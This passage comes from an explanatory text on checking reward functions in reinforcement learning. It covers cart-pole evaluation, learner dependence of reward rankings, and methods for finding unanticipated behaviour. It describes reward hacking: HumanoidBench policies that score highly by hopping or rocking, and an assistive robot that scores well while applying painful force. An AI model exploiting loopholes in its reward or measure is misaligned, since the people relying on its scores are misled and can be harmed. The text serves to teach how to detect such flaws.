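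Nobody has yet asked people to compare imagined trajectories, and it is unclear whether they could do so sensibly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also did not train policies on the finished rewards, because training was too expensive. Their 500 trajectories came from learners training on the target reward, so a learner trained on the EARS reward might find a loophole that none of those trajectories contains.

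### Judging the trained policy

A trained policy's return under its own reward is a poor measure of its quality and cannot be compared with a return under a different reward. Lange and colleagues therefore judged the policies on their physical cart and pole by two measures from control engineering. They counted the steps until the pole came within 10 degrees of upright and stayed there (the settling time), and measured its average angle from upright after that (the remaining error).

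These measures changed which policy the researchers chose. In one training run, the policy after episode 74 had the lowest cost in its single test. The researchers then gave it and several later policies five longer tests each, of up to four minutes, from different starting positions.

| Policy | Settling time (steps) | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| After episode 74 (lowest cost in a single test) | 75.6 | 1.68° |
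| After episode 105 | 844.8 | 1.48° |
| After episode 134 | 71.4 | 1.24° |

The policy after episode 134 was the steadiest of the three and settled at least as fast as the others. The policy after episode 105 had looked fine in its single test but dropped the pole in several of the longer tests.

Lange and colleagues found two reasons why cost had been misleading. Most of the cost comes from the swing-up, so a policy that swings the pole up quickly can have a low cost even if it balances the pole less well. The single tests were also easier for early policies, because the pole was often still swinging from the previous episode when a test began. As training went on, the computer took longer over its updates, which gave the pole time to come to rest.

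The designer can then score each trained policy under the other rewards, as with Mukherjee's three carts, to tell whether the search failed to find a good policy or the reward was badly chosen.

An independent measure can have loopholes too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write rewards, train policies on them and revise the rewards. One of the test suites, HumanoidBench, has its own rules for scoring how a simulated human body walks or crawls. Of 67 trained policies, nine reached more than 75 percent of the available score, but two of the researchers watched the videos and judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple programs that made the body hop backwards or rock in place, and these scored about as well. A designer can test any reward or measure with little effort by writing a deliberately silly policy and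 scoring it.

Watching videos of a robot cannot replace measuring what it does. Raters' judgments of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the official score for simple arm tasks (0.78), but only weakly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for HumanoidBench (0.26). One assistive robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A viewer can hardly see contact force, so it has to be measured.

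### Changing the learner

A reward that passes all these checks may still work with one learner and fail with another. Booth and colleagues' rankings of rewards, which had changed almost completely with the discount factor or the learning rate, also depended on the algorithm. The researchers trained Q-learning, PPO, DDQN (a variant of DQN) and A2C (an actor-critic method) on each of 107 rewards that their participants had written. The score was the number of steps without hunger, out of a million (5,000 episodes of 200 steps).

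Agents trained on one reward averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues had chosen this reward because of its large gap, so luck probably contributed. When they repeated the training 30 times with each algorithm, the averages were roughly 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still large gap.

Across all 107 rewards, the rankings from PPO and A2C agreed most, at 0.25 on the scale where 1 means the same order. The other five pairs of algorithms scored from −0.08 to 0.13. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since each average came from only ten runs and rewards of similar quality can swap ranks by chance.

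The participants had also fitted their rewards to their own learners. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout, 15 had discarded an earlier reward that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, scored at least 20,000 higher (four steps per episode) than the one they submitted. One person discarded a reward that averaged 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that averaged 1,031, though not every gap was this large. All this evidence comes from one small grid task.

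A reward tuned to one learner may be good enough for someone who needs a single working controller. It becomes a problem when that person changes the algorithm, or when a researcher claims that one shape of reward is better than another. In an experiment with one algorithm, the reward that performs best may do so only because it suits that learner's settings. Starting values also matter, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' flag task.

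A fair comparison of the three shapes would therefore test each one with several algorithms, starting tables and random seeds, and report both the average and the spread of the results. For Mukherjee's cart, three shapes, two algorithms, two starting tables and ten seeds would make 120 training runs. With at most 150,000 steps per run, the total would be no more than 18 million steps, which takes little computation when the learner is only a table. If one shape did best under nearly all of these conditions, that would be good evidence that it is the best of the three for this cart.

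Booth and colleagues suggest defining two versions of the reward. One states the task and is used for evaluation. The other helps the agent learn, and the designer tunes it like any other setting.

### Behaviour nobody wrote down

The main weakness of a trajectory list is that it contains only the trajectories somebody thought of. The designers of the brick-stacking reward would probably have listed an arm that drops the brick or never touches it, but not one that turns the brick upside down. Their reward could have ranked every trajectory on such a list correctly.

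Learners can supply some of the missing trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues built their 2025 list from agents that had trained for a while on different rewards, because trajectories from only one part of the task may not reveal faults elsewhere. A designer can do the same with short training runs, adding any surprising behaviour to the list and ranking it. CARD, a system covered in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, automates part of this by checking, before training, whether a new reward ranks successful trajectories from earlier rounds above failed ones. This can save training time, but CARD did not consistently do better than the other systems in the comparison. A weak learner may never reach the behaviour that a stronger one will find, as with the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues saw in larger networks.

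Another approach is to search for situations instead of behaviours. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that proposes new test environments to the designer of a self-driving car's reward. In simulations, this led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. In one of the most useful environments, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, a case that a designer might have skipped as too easy.

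*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers will always fail to consider some situations. A designer usually writes a reward with particular training scenarios in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those scenarios and weaker evidence elsewhere. The method infers which goals could have led the designer to write that reward, then plans cautiously in unfamiliar situations by taking all of those goals into account. For instance, if no training scenario contained lava, the reward gives little evidence of whether the designer minds the robot crossing it, so a cautious robot would go around.
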